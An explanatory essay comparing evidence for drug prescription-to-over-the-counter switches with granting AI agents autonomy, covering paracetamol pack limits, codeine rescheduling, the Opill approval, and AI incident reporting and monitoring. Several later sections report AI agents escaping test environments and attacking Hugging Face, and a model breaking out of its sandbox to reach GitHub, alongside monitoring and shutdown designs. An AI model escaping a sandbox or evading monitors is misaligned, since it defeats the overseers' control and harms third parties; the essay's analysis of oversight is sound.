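Reporting habits also change over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, lists several reasons, including media attention, new legal requirements and the novelty of a drug. A switch often brings publicity and a new product, so reports may rise even if the drug is causing no more harm than before. In the European Union's database, much of the growth in reports came from patients describing non-serious reactions after the law changed in 2012. A switch can also reduce reporting, because it removes the doctor who might have recognised and reported a reaction.

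### Counting the users

Even a complete list of injuries would not give a rate of harm without the number of people who took the drug:

rate of harm = reports / (share of cases reported × number of users)

Insurance records help estimate how many people use a prescription drug. The German study of children used reimbursed prescriptions, which leave out anything a family bought over the counter. Sales figures fill part of this gap, but they count packs rather than users, and one person may buy several packs a year or share a single pack with others.

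Suppose a company sells 2 million packs in a year and receives 60 reports of a reaction. The share of reactions that get reported could be 6 percent or 47.5 percent, and the number of users could be 500,000 or 2 million.

| Share reported | 500,000 users | 2 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 47.5% | about 1 in 4,000 | about 1 in 16,000 |

The same 60 reports could reflect rates that differ by a factor of about 32. A regulator might leave a drug on sale at the lowest of these rates and withdraw it at the highest.

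One way to narrow the range is to look actively for reactions in a smaller group. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, for a glaucoma medicine and artificial tears made by their employer, Laboratorios Sophia. They compared the number of reactions people had reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number an active surveillance study had found per 10,000 daily doses used. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share reported. Both figures are per dose, so the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many people were using the drops.

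Poison centres hear quickly about overdoses, but they learn only what callers tell them. A parent may call about a child who turns out to be fine, and someone who goes straight to hospital may never call. The records also tend to count events instead of people, as *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* points out for Australian data. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports an estimated 50,000 hospital presentations a year for overdoses of paracetamol alone, by 36,000 people.

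Sales data can mislead in a different way. *A one-year observational study of all hospitalized and fatal acute poisonings*, from Oslo, found that nonprescription paracetamol accounted for 82 percent of the city's paracetamol poisonings but only 58 percent of the paracetamol doses sold in Norway. Prescription paracetamol accounted for the remaining 18 percent of poisonings and 42 percent of doses:

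(82 / 58) / (18 / 42) = 3.3

Per dose sold, the nonprescription product was involved in about 3.3 times as many poisonings. This may not mean that selling it freely causes poisonings, since people who take an overdose may use whichever product they have at home. When Norway allowed shops other than pharmacies to sell paracetamol, national sales rose by 26 percent, but hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning in Oslo did not change significantly. A before-and-after comparison is better evidence of causation than the ratio, though a single city has too few admissions to rule out a small increase.

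### Britain's smaller packs of paracetamol

A new restriction on a drug creates a natural experiment, because it starts on a known date and researchers can see whether harm changes with it. In September 1998 Britain limited packs of paracetamol to 16 tablets in general shops and 32 in pharmacies. Retailers also agreed to sell no more than 32 tablets at a time, although the legal maximum was 100.

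Smaller packs could help because many overdoses are impulsive, and a smaller pack leaves fewer tablets in the home. Researchers who interviewed people treated in hospital after an overdose found that most had thought about it only very briefly beforehand, and that the tablets were often already in the home.

Deaths in England and Wales fell by 27 percent, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the rule to 154 a year in the six years after it. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) takes these figures from *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues, 2007), which found little evidence that the rule caused the drop.

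An interrupted time-series analysis estimates the trend before a change, extends it forward, and compares it with what happened. A simple version is:

deaths = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the rule

Here "after" is 0 before the rule and 1 from then on. b measures any decline already under way, c measures a sudden drop when the rule begins, and d measures a change in the slope afterwards. However, c and d also include the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as better hospital care or a general fall in suicide.

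Morgan and colleagues therefore compared paracetamol deaths with other fatal poisonings, which the pack limits should have affected much less. If those other deaths had fallen by 20 percent over the same years, we would expect about 170 paracetamol deaths a year without the limits, and the estimated effect of the limits would shrink from 58 fewer deaths a year to 16. If the other deaths had fallen by 27 percent, the estimated effect would be zero.

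Keith Hawton and colleagues published a longer analysis in 2013, covering the 11 years after the rule. They estimated that there were 765 fewer deaths than expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 43 percent. Trends in other poisonings and in suicide generally had been the main reason to doubt the earlier result, but allowing for them barely changed the estimate. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61 percent, though the number of transplants did not clearly fall. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a Scottish paper, gives 61 percent as the fall in deaths and transplants, which overstates the effect on deaths.

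A sceptic might doubt that one rule explains the whole decline, and evidence from Scotland gives that doubt some support. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports that the benefits seen in England and Wales did not appear there. Ireland introduced tighter limits in 2001 (12 tablets in general shops, 24 in pharmacies and one pack per purchase), and calls to its poison centre suggested that overdoses became smaller over the next two years. The British rule probably saved lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

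Overdoses are still common despite the rule. England has an estimated 50,000 hospital presentations a year, and Scotland has about 5,800 admissions. A limit on quantity can make each overdose less dangerous without preventing many of them, so someone who counted only overdoses might have judged the rule a failure. Similarly, an AI agent with a daily spending cap may make as many mistakes as before, so the developer has to measure the size of the losses to see any benefit.

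### Codeine and loperamide

Australia went further with codeine, an opioid painkiller, and made it prescription-only again in February 2018. *Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence* reports that calls to poison centres fell by 50.8 percent and hospitalisations by 53 percent, and that Canada and Ireland saw similar trends after tightening their rules. A drop this large is less likely to reflect a gradual trend than the slower decline in British paracetamol deaths is.

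Harm can also move elsewhere when people lose access to a drug. In Australia, the use of other drugs that cause dependence did not increase, but some people did go to their doctors for codeine. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used records from 464 general practice clinics in Victoria and found that codeine prescribing rose by 76 people per 10,000 in the month after the change. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a doctor is better placed than a shop assistant to notice that someone has become dependent.

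Sales of paracetamol and ibuprofen also rose, as Maher, McCoy and colleagues (2024) note in *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*. Australian shops had sold codeine in tablets that also contained one of these painkillers, so some of the extra sales probably replaced what people had been getting from those tablets. Sales figures cannot show whether former codeine users were taking more of either drug, so Maher and colleagues followed individual patients.

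The Australian evidence is strong on poisonings but weaker on pain. Someone who puts up with a bad back because they can't get a doctor's appointment will not appear in poison centre or hospital records.

Regulators can also restrict a drug without making it prescription-only again. Loperamide treats diarrhoea, but some people misuse it in very large amounts for its opioid effects, and this can cause dangerous heart rhythms. In 2019 the FDA approved packaging changes that limited cartons of tablets and capsules to 48 mg and put each dose in its own compartment. The drug stayed available without a prescription, which suits most buyers, but the packaging doesn't stop anyone from buying several cartons.

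A developer has a similar range of options, from lowering a spending cap to requiring human approval for every action again. It can also test them better than Britain or Australia could, by restricting a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves. The comparison has to include harm outside the restricted feature. If Anthropic tightened Claude Code's normal mode, for example, more users might switch to the mode that skips permission checks, in which a quarter of interactive sessions already began. Total harm might then not fall, even though harm in the normal mode did.

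### What developers measure

Companies that run agents on their own servers have much better records of use than drug regulators do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

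Anthropic interprets the rise in both figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving mostly satisfied users in the experienced group.

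An interruption is not an adverse event, since users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. These figures don't measure whether it stopped at the right moments, and doing so would require a test with known answers.

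About 8,000 of the sampled actions by customers' agents, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 agent tools, or 21 percent, in their strictest class, for tools whose actions nobody can undo. The studies used different definitions and tools, but much of the gap may reflect how often agents use each tool, since an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends.

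Anthropic also found that 80 percent of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and that 73 percent had some apparent human involvement. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified a human where there was none. Anthropic could not tell whether an apparent financial trade was real, or whether an apparent data theft was a security test.

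A more serious limitation is that Anthropic cannot reliably connect separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it may miss harm, such as a data leak, that comes only from a combination of actions. For Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and it later analysed about 400,000 of them from about 235,000 people. It can therefore distinguish one person with repeated trouble from many people with one problem each.

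The autonomy study doesn't count how many actions harmed someone. Drug regulators often know about some injuries but not how many people took the drug. AI developers can count every action their agents took, but they can't tell from their logs which ones did harm, because a wrong invoice that causes trouble for a client looks like any other entry.

Active surveillance could estimate how many harmful errors go unreported. A developer could select actions at random and ask the users and recipients a month later what happened. Suppose this follow-up found 20 harmful errors per 10,000 actions, while users had complained about only two per 10,000. Complaints would then be revealing about 10 percent of the harmful errors. The developer could also copy the American rule on drug labels and put a contact address in every message an agent sends, because the person harmed by a mistake is often not the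 user.

Anthropic recommends this kind of investment in monitoring, though not this particular method. It also advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because it expects that rule to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from that advice. But its own testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, which suggests that a law requiring approval would not guarantee much protection.

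### Incident databases and reporting laws

Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, accepts submissions from anyone and links each incident to published reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Both help people learn what can go wrong, but a journalist is unlikely to write about an agent that paid the same electricity bill twice, and neither database counts the uses that went well.

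Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that develop the largest AI models to report some safety incidents. The section on reporting, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public may also submit reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

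A report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not have to state how often the model had done the same kind of task safely, so the office could not calculate an incident rate. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised and combined data.

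California's SB 53 covers few incidents because its definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover even this attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

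California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that an attack involving hundreds of agents lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026), the state claims the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, or at most 35 percent.

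These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the incidents involved research models, not agents whose users had granted them authority, but they still illustrate two kinds of under-reporting. A company may know of an incident and not disclose it, which is what the state alleges. It may also not know of the incident, in which case it has no record to subpoena. OpenAI, for example, has said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

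OpenAI has since created an internal process for employees to flag safety incidents for possible publication, with disagreements going to its Safety Advisory Group, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI still decides what to disclose, whereas a drug company must report a serious adverse event when it hears of one.

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Under one, in force since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models the Act covers.

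The second duty applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Many office and shopping agents probably won't count as high-risk.

So as of December 2026, a developer in either place can release an agent that sends invoices without approval, and the developer has no general duty under these laws to report incorrect invoices. California may extend its requirements. On 18 November the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

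### An agent that lost its access

OpenAI has described a case in which it took back an agent's permissions and later restored some. The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had used internally on mathematics, including the work that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The model could work unsupervised for long periods, which also gave it more opportunities to take actions that users had not authorised, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

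In one incident, the model was trying to submit a proposed code change to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but its sandbox blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then submitted the change. According to OpenAI, earlier models had stopped at this point.

OpenAI halted access to the model during its limited internal release and studied the incidents. It wrote new tests based on them, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. Then it released the model again with restrictions.

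Turning incidents into tests is a good habit because it lets the developer check that the next version does not repeat a known failure. These tests do not show how the agent will behave when it meets a different obstacle. To test that, the developer needs new cases that nobody used while fixing the model.

OpenAI also concluded that when a model works for hours or weeks, monitors need to follow its whole sequence of actions rather than only check each one separately. Anthropic would find this difficult with customers' agents because it cannot reliably link each agent's requests to one another.

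### How fast a permission can be withdrawn

Drug rules change slowly. Australia's regulator announced its codeine decision in December 2016, more than a year before it took effect. Its limits on paracetamol packs, announced in 2023, took effect in February 2025, too recently for anyone to evaluate them fully. Regulators can recall a contaminated batch much faster, but tablets people have already bought may stay in their cupboards for years.

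OpenAI can stop a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to. The company's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the computing jobs in which its researchers run models, including training and testing jobs. If this system fails, the models' output stops. This is a sensible default because a fault in the safety system interrupts work instead of leaving models unsupervised. By contrast, when a drug regulator fails to act, the drug stays on sale.

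The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to stop the job. For an agent that does harm at a steady rate, the total is:

harm = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

Suppose it takes 60 hours to notice a problem, and the decision to stop the agent is immediate but takes an hour to carry out. Stopping the agent in 35 seconds instead of an hour would prevent less than 2 percent of the harm, while noticing the problem after six hours instead of 60 would prevent almost 90 percent. OpenAI says that in the Hugging Face attack, it did not know there was anything to stop until the victim contacted it.

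OpenAI has also worked on the earlier steps. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes monitors that track all activity by its most capable research models. According to EconoTimes, if one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. In September, monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

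An automatic pause works well when software can recognise the forbidden event. Reaching the internet from a closed environment is fairly easy to define, but a monitor meant to catch a reasonable-looking invoice sent to the wrong client would need to know which client was right. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the evaluation group METR told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions to restrain them. How long a problem goes unnoticed then depends on how often those monitors miss things.

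Control Room also covers OpenAI's research, not the agents its customers use. OpenAI could presumably disable a Dots feature quickly, since dots run on its cloud computers. It would have less control over an agent that a customer runs with a downloaded model.

Restoring a permission takes longer than removing it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after the July attack, and that its largest planned training runs of one type were still on hold in August. A developer that expects a long investigation after every halt may hesitate to order a halt. Automatic pauses reduce this problem, as long as the people who want the work to continue cannot easily switch them off.

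Withdrawing permission suddenly can also cause harm. The long notice before Australia's codeine change gave people who depended on the drug time to see a doctor. An agent halted while moving a company's customer records could leave some in the old system and some in the new one, with nobody sure which copy is current. Before granting permission, developers should practice halting the agent partway through real tasks and check that a person can take over the work.

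## How regulators weigh incomplete evidence

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a switch even when one study has gone well, another has failed and nobody has run a third. They can't add the results together, because a self-selection score and a rate of liver injury have no common unit. One approach is to list everything the switch would change, judge how likely and how serious each change is, and compare the result with leaving the drug on prescription.

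### The value tree

Brass, Lofstedt and Renn published a framework for assessing the benefits and risks of nonprescription drugs in 2011. It centres on a "value tree", a diagram with fixed branches for the types of benefit and risk that any such drug might have. Analysts add the particular benefits and risks of the drug they are considering. The benefit branches are easier access, better clinical outcomes, better public health, more involvement of people in their own care, and savings. The risk branches are accidental misuse, worse outcomes because people manage a condition alone, deliberate misuse, deliberate overdose, and accidental swallowing, for example by a child.

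Only changes that the switch would cause belong on the tree. If a tablet gives one user in 50 a headache whether or not a doctor prescribed it, analysts leave the headaches out. Analysts do include a patient who would have seen a doctor about chest pain but will not because of the switch.

*Evidence for benefits and risks of tadalafil as a non-prescription medicine* (Miller, May and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an erectile dysfunction drug that Germans could get only on prescription. Four urologists, a cardiologist and a pharmacist heard the evidence, then independently rated each item's likelihood and clinical impact, each on a scale from 0 to 3. When their ratings for an item were more than a point apart, they discussed it and rated it again. Multiplying the average likelihood by the average impact gives a score from 0 to 9, and a risk that scores 3 or more is generally a concern.

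| Effect of selling tadalafil without a prescription | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer barriers to treatment | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Less use of counterfeit tablets | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Interaction with riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Use by men without erectile dysfunction | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Interaction with nitrates | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

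The scores, calculated from unrounded averages, ranged from 2.8 to 5.4 for the benefits and from 0.2 to 2.2 for the risks, so the panel favoured the switch.

The ratings show where the experts disagreed, which a simple vote in favour would have hidden. One of the six did not expect the switch to lead to more diagnoses of underlying conditions such as heart disease, while others thought this quite likely.

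I would trust the scores much less. The panel rated a riociguat interaction as more likely than a nitrate interaction. Yet Germans took about 136 million daily doses of nitrates and a similar drug in 2020, enough for roughly 370,000 people every day. The disease that riociguat was first used for affects at most 60 people per million in Europe, or about 5,000 Germans. The panel may have expected more riociguat use because doctors had begun prescribing it for a second disease, or it may have been thinking of the risk to each person who takes it, and we can't tell which from a likelihood score of 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

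IMI PROTECT's *A value tree for BR assessment of non-prescription drugs* makes two further criticisms. The first is that people may simply count the benefits and risks on the tree. The original example, on nicotine replacement, had four benefits and five risks. The tadalafil tree has seven benefits and 14 risks, so counting would reverse the panel's conclusion. The second is that analysts may struggle with an item that belongs to two branches. If a man feels better because he can finally get treatment, that could count under both access and clinical outcomes.

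According to The Pink Sheet's *Risk/Benefit Value Tool Could Trim Guesswork From OTC Switch Attempts*, the World Self Medication Industry and related trade groups created the framework. Companies that sell nonprescription drugs therefore helped decide what counts as a benefit, though that does not make the framework wrong.

After the Institute of Medicine called for a more systematic approach in 2007, the FDA developed its own framework for all new drugs, as *Applied behavioral and decision sciences* recounts. It covers the condition, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. The Tan Sheet's *CDER Benefit/Risk Assessment Tool Has Room For OTC Considerations* reported that Brass, a former chair of the FDA's nonprescription advisory committee, considered the two frameworks compatible. However, the FDA does not consider cost in its decisions, as the organisers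 of the Duke-Margolis meeting pointed out, so the branch for savings would not count there.

### A contraceptive pill without a prescription

The FDA approved norgestrel, a daily contraceptive pill, for prescription use in 1973. Its maker stopped selling it in 2005 for commercial reasons. In 2015 another company, HRA Pharma, began discussing a switch to over-the-counter sale with the FDA, and in June 2022 it applied to sell the pill that way as Opill.

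Norgestrel contains a progestin, a type of hormone, but no oestrogen, so it lacks many of the known risks of combined pills, such as blood clots in older smokers. It has two main drawbacks. Someone who takes it more than three hours late needs to use a condom for the next two days. Progestins may also make some cancers grow or return, so women who have had breast cancer should not take it.

HRA Pharma ran a self-selection study with 206 women with current or past breast cancer. The company counted six wrong choices, a success rate of 97 percent, NBC Chicago reported. The FDA scored the study more strictly and found a success rate of 95 percent, or about ten wrong choices. The lower confidence limit was 91 percent, just above the 90 percent threshold the agency typically sets for its most important endpoints.

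This result is the opposite of the orlistat pattern, where people understood the warnings but didn't apply them to themselves. In HRA Pharma's comprehension study, understanding of the breast cancer warning fell well short of its target, yet the women it concerned mostly chose correctly. A member of the FDA's advisory committee gave a likely reason: breast cancer patients almost always have an oncologist who tells them to avoid hormones. The women's correct choices therefore partly reflect their oncologists' advice. Similar reliance on doctors was a problem in Merck's lovastatin trial, but it matters less here because these women would still have their oncologists after the switch.

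Murry (2023), in *Decisional Memorandum*, which explains the FDA's decision, also compared the wrong choices with existing practice. When the study began, 11 of the 206 women (about 5 percent) already had prescriptions for hormonal contraceptives, and about 5 percent chose one based on the label. The comparison is rough, because choosing a pill in a study is not the same as taking it, and a prescriber may have had reasons we don't know about. Still, it doesn't suggest that the prescription requirement was preventing nearly all such use.

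Only 5 percent of the study's participants had limited literacy. The FDA usually asks for about a third, though it accepts fewer when a condition makes recruitment difficult. Another warning told people with unexplained bleeding between periods to see a doctor first, since bleeding can be a sign of cancer. In the self-selection phase of the actual use trial, more than half of the participants who had such bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor wrongly said the pill was appropriate for them.

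### More tablets than the company had supplied

The actual use trial, called ACCESS, was supposed to show whether people would take norgestrel every day at about the same time. Participants recorded their tablets in an electronic diary. A previous trial had ended early because of technical failures with its diary, so the company changed its data system for ACCESS.

This time, 30 percent of participants made impossible diary reports of taking more tablets than they had received. According to the National Center for Health Research's *Testimony at the FDA Advisory Committee Hearing on OTC Access to Norgestrel*, two-thirds of this group exceeded their supply by over 20 percent. Among the other participants, 39 percent reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day, and some entries showed five.

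Murry thought most of these people had over-reported rather than taken extra pills. Possible causes included a badly designed diary, excessive and confusing prompts, and payments for making entries. Neither the company nor the FDA's inspectors found a definite cause.

The FDA (2023) said in its briefing document for the advisory meeting that the implausible records cast doubt on all the data from the use phase. The concern was justified, because a diary that could contain entries for tablets that did not exist could also contain entries for days when someone forgot to take one. Those false entries would be hard to spot, since one tablet a day looks normal.

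Pregnancies are harder to misreport. Researchers measure them with the Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies per 100 women in a year of 28-day cycles:

Pearl Index = pregnancies × 13 × 100 / number of cycles

The FDA counted nine pregnancies among all users, for an index of 3.4. When it excluded people with implausible records, eight pregnancies remained and the index rose to 4.4. These figures are enough to estimate the number of cycles in each group, and from that the pregnancy rate among the people the FDA excluded.

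| Participants | Pregnancies | Cycles (approximate) | Pearl Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 9 | 3,440 | 3.4 |
| Plausible records | 8 | 2,360 | 4.4 |
| Implausible records | 1 | 1,080 | 1.2 |

If the people with implausible records had been taking their pills erratically, we might expect more pregnancies among them, not fewer. But one pregnancy is very little evidence, and the true rate in that group could be as high as about 7. The cycle count also relies partly on the faulty diaries. At most, the table makes erratic pill-taking a somewhat less likely explanation for the implausible records.

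### The vote and the approval

The FDA put its doubts to a joint meeting of two advisory committees on 9 and 10 May 2023. It asked whether there was sufficient information to conclude that people would use the pill properly enough for the benefits to exceed the risks. All 17 voting members said yes, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023).

Their reasons had little to do with the trial. Members generally relied on clinical or scientific experience and on the expected benefit to public health, Murry noted, and showed no significant concern about the problems in the data. One member who voted yes still had questions about the improbable dosing, HBW Insight reported. According to the minutes, members also did not comment on how the data's limitations affected conclusions about people with limited literacy. They did argue that this group had the most to gain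 from easier access, which may be true but does not show whether the group can follow the instructions.

The committee members also read the bleeding results more favourably than FDA staff had. The staff stressed that nearly a quarter of users with unexplained bleeding had never spoken to a health professional about it, before or during the study. The members were reassured that 72 percent had.

The FDA approved the switch on 13 July 2023. According to Murry's memo, the implausible records were the hardest part of the decision, and the FDA approved the pill mainly because it was likely to prevent pregnancies that would otherwise happen. Condoms and spermicides, the existing nonprescription options, fail for about 14 to 28 percent of users in a year. The FDA expected norgestrel to fail for perhaps 7 percent or somewhat more in everyday use. When they joined ACCESS, 35 percent of participants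 had been using no contraception, and 85 percent of people in that situation would normally become pregnant within a year. Averaged across all participants' previous methods, the expected pregnancy rate was 38 to 41 percent.

On those figures, norgestrel could fail five times as often as expected and still leave the average participant slightly better off. This is a strong argument for approval, since no plausible correction to the diaries would make the pill that bad. But the margin depends heavily on the people who had been using nothing:

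0.35 × 85 = about 30 of the 38 to 41 percentage points

Some of the 35 percent of participants who had used no contraception may not have been having sex, in which case their risk of pregnancy was far below 85 percent. For the other 65 percent, the expected rate is about 13 to 17 percent. Norgestrel then looks roughly twice as good as their previous methods, rather than five times as good, and with that smaller advantage, reliable data on daily use would have been well worth having. Murry acknowledged that people who switched to norgestrel from an implant or an intrauterine device would be more likely to become pregnant.

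Murry also accepted that a few women with hormone-sensitive cancers would probably buy the pill by mistake and that some of them might be harmed, but judged in the memo that this harm was likely to be smaller than the benefit of preventing a large number of unintended pregnancies. I think that judgement was correct. However, the people who bear the risk are mostly not the people who benefit, and a total of benefits and harms does not show this.

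The approval came with changes to the packaging. Only 83 percent of people in the comprehension study understood what to do after taking a tablet late, so the company added the advice to the blister pack, which users see every day. Only 76 percent understood that the pill is not emergency contraception, so the company had to state this on the front of the box. For future trials, the FDA wants companies to show that a diary records correctly before they rely on it.

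Lovastatin's switch was rejected even though its use trial had no record-keeping problems comparable to those in norgestrel's. The outcomes differed mostly because the trials served different purposes. Norgestrel's trial left the size of the benefit uncertain, but almost any plausible size favoured approval. Lovastatin's trial showed that many people took the drug when it was not suitable for them, and advisers had no similarly large benefit to weigh against this.

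The use trial's failure did not change the outcome, which raises the question of why HRA Pharma had to run it. Part of the reason is that a different failure might have changed the outcome. Thirty pregnancies instead of nine would have been hard to ignore. Before a trial, a company and a regulator could agree which results would stop an approval, and leave out any measurement that could not affect the decision.

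### Why regulators refuse switches

Rejected and withdrawn applications, as well as approvals, show how regulators weigh evidence. In an analysis published in January 2026, Uliana and colleagues examined such applications for 19 drugs in eight countries (summarised in Drug Topics' *Evolving Regulatory Criteria Fuel Rx-to-OTC Rejections*, 2026). The main reasons for rejection or withdrawal fell into three groups: the drug's safety, doubts about whether people could diagnose and manage the condition themselves, and concerns about behaviour and misuse.

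These match the usual criteria for a switch, so they are not surprising. Countries also reached inconsistent decisions, which is more interesting. Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, since countries differ in things like nitrate use and access to a pharmacist. But if two regulators see the same study and only one considers it adequate, a company cannot tell from the study alone what it still has to prove.

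Researchers also cannot tell from a list of reasons for refusal which concerns decide the outcome, because approved drugs can raise the same concerns. The FDA approved norgestrel, for example, despite concerns about safety, self-management and behaviour. Researchers would have to compare refused drugs with approved ones that raised the same concerns.

### Changes to American switch policy

The American government wants more switches, and several of its recent steps concern what evidence companies must supply. In December 2025 the FDA published a request for information, and *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (Livornese, 2025) lists its seven questions. In three of them, the FDA asked which scientific barriers most limit access to nonprescription drugs, what new tools or data sources could help, and whether people could safely treat diseases that have not traditionally had nonprescription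 drugs. The comment period ran until 2 February 2026, and the answers informed the Duke-Margolis meeting.

In its overview at that meeting, the FDA said the United States already had more than twice as many nonprescription active ingredients as any European country. This weakens the common complaint that American rules are unusually strict, although the count does not show whether the right ingredients are available.

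In a law of 12 November 2025, Congress required the FDA to publish guidance by May 2027 that makes its standards for nonprescription approvals clearer and more predictable, especially for prescription drugs with well-established safety records. Hogan Lovells' *FDA to publish guidance to improve the Rx to OTC switch* explains that companies may also request a meeting to plan an application, including the design of any studies. The FDA can make its requirements clearer without making them more lenient. HRA Pharma won approval eight years after its first meetings with the FDA, and early agreement on a working diary might have saved some of that time.

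The law gave the FDA until November 2026 to develop a plan for involving outside groups in identifying good candidates for a switch. The GAO, Congress's auditor, has until October 2027 to report on how many switches the FDA approves, how long approval takes and what gets in the way. Hogan Lovells's list of topics for that report does not include harm after a switch. If Congress judges the FDA by the number and speed of its approvals, the agency has little reason to spend money on studying what happens after a switch.

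The FDA has also asked for comments on letting companies other than a drug's original applicant seek a switch, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on Rx-to-non-Rx switches* reports. These companies would use the 505(b)(2) pathway, which lets an applicant rely partly on studies it did not carry out. This could help when the original company sees no profit in a switch, but the new applicant may not have the original company's full safety records. The FDA would have to decide how much published evidence can substitute for those records.

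Commissioner Makary had promised to cut red tape for nonprescription drugs. His resignation does not remove the deadlines, because they are in the law.

### Four agent actions

A developer could use the same approach to decide whether an AI agent still needs approval for a type of action. In the example below, all ratings, prices and error rates are made up unless they come from a named study.

| Action | Benefit of dropping review | Worst foreseeable error | Missing evidence |
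|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a calendar change | One fewer click for each draft | The user accepts a draft that moves a hospital appointment | How often users notice a wrong draft |
| Emailing a known contact | Faster replies, and no approval for each message | A confidential file goes to the wrong contact | How many emails in 1,000 do harm |
| Buying within a daily cap | Purchases go through while the user is busy or asleep | The agent buys unwanted goods up to the cap every day | How long users take to notice |
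| Deleting production data (the live data a business runs on) | A few minutes of an engineer's time | Customers' records are gone for good | Whether the backups work, and how often the agent picks the wrong data |

It would be tempting to score these errors as the tadalafil panel did.

| Error | Likelihood (0–3) | Impact (0–3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time in a calendar draft | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
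| Confidential file to the wrong contact | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Unwanted purchases up to the cap | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Permanent loss of production data | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

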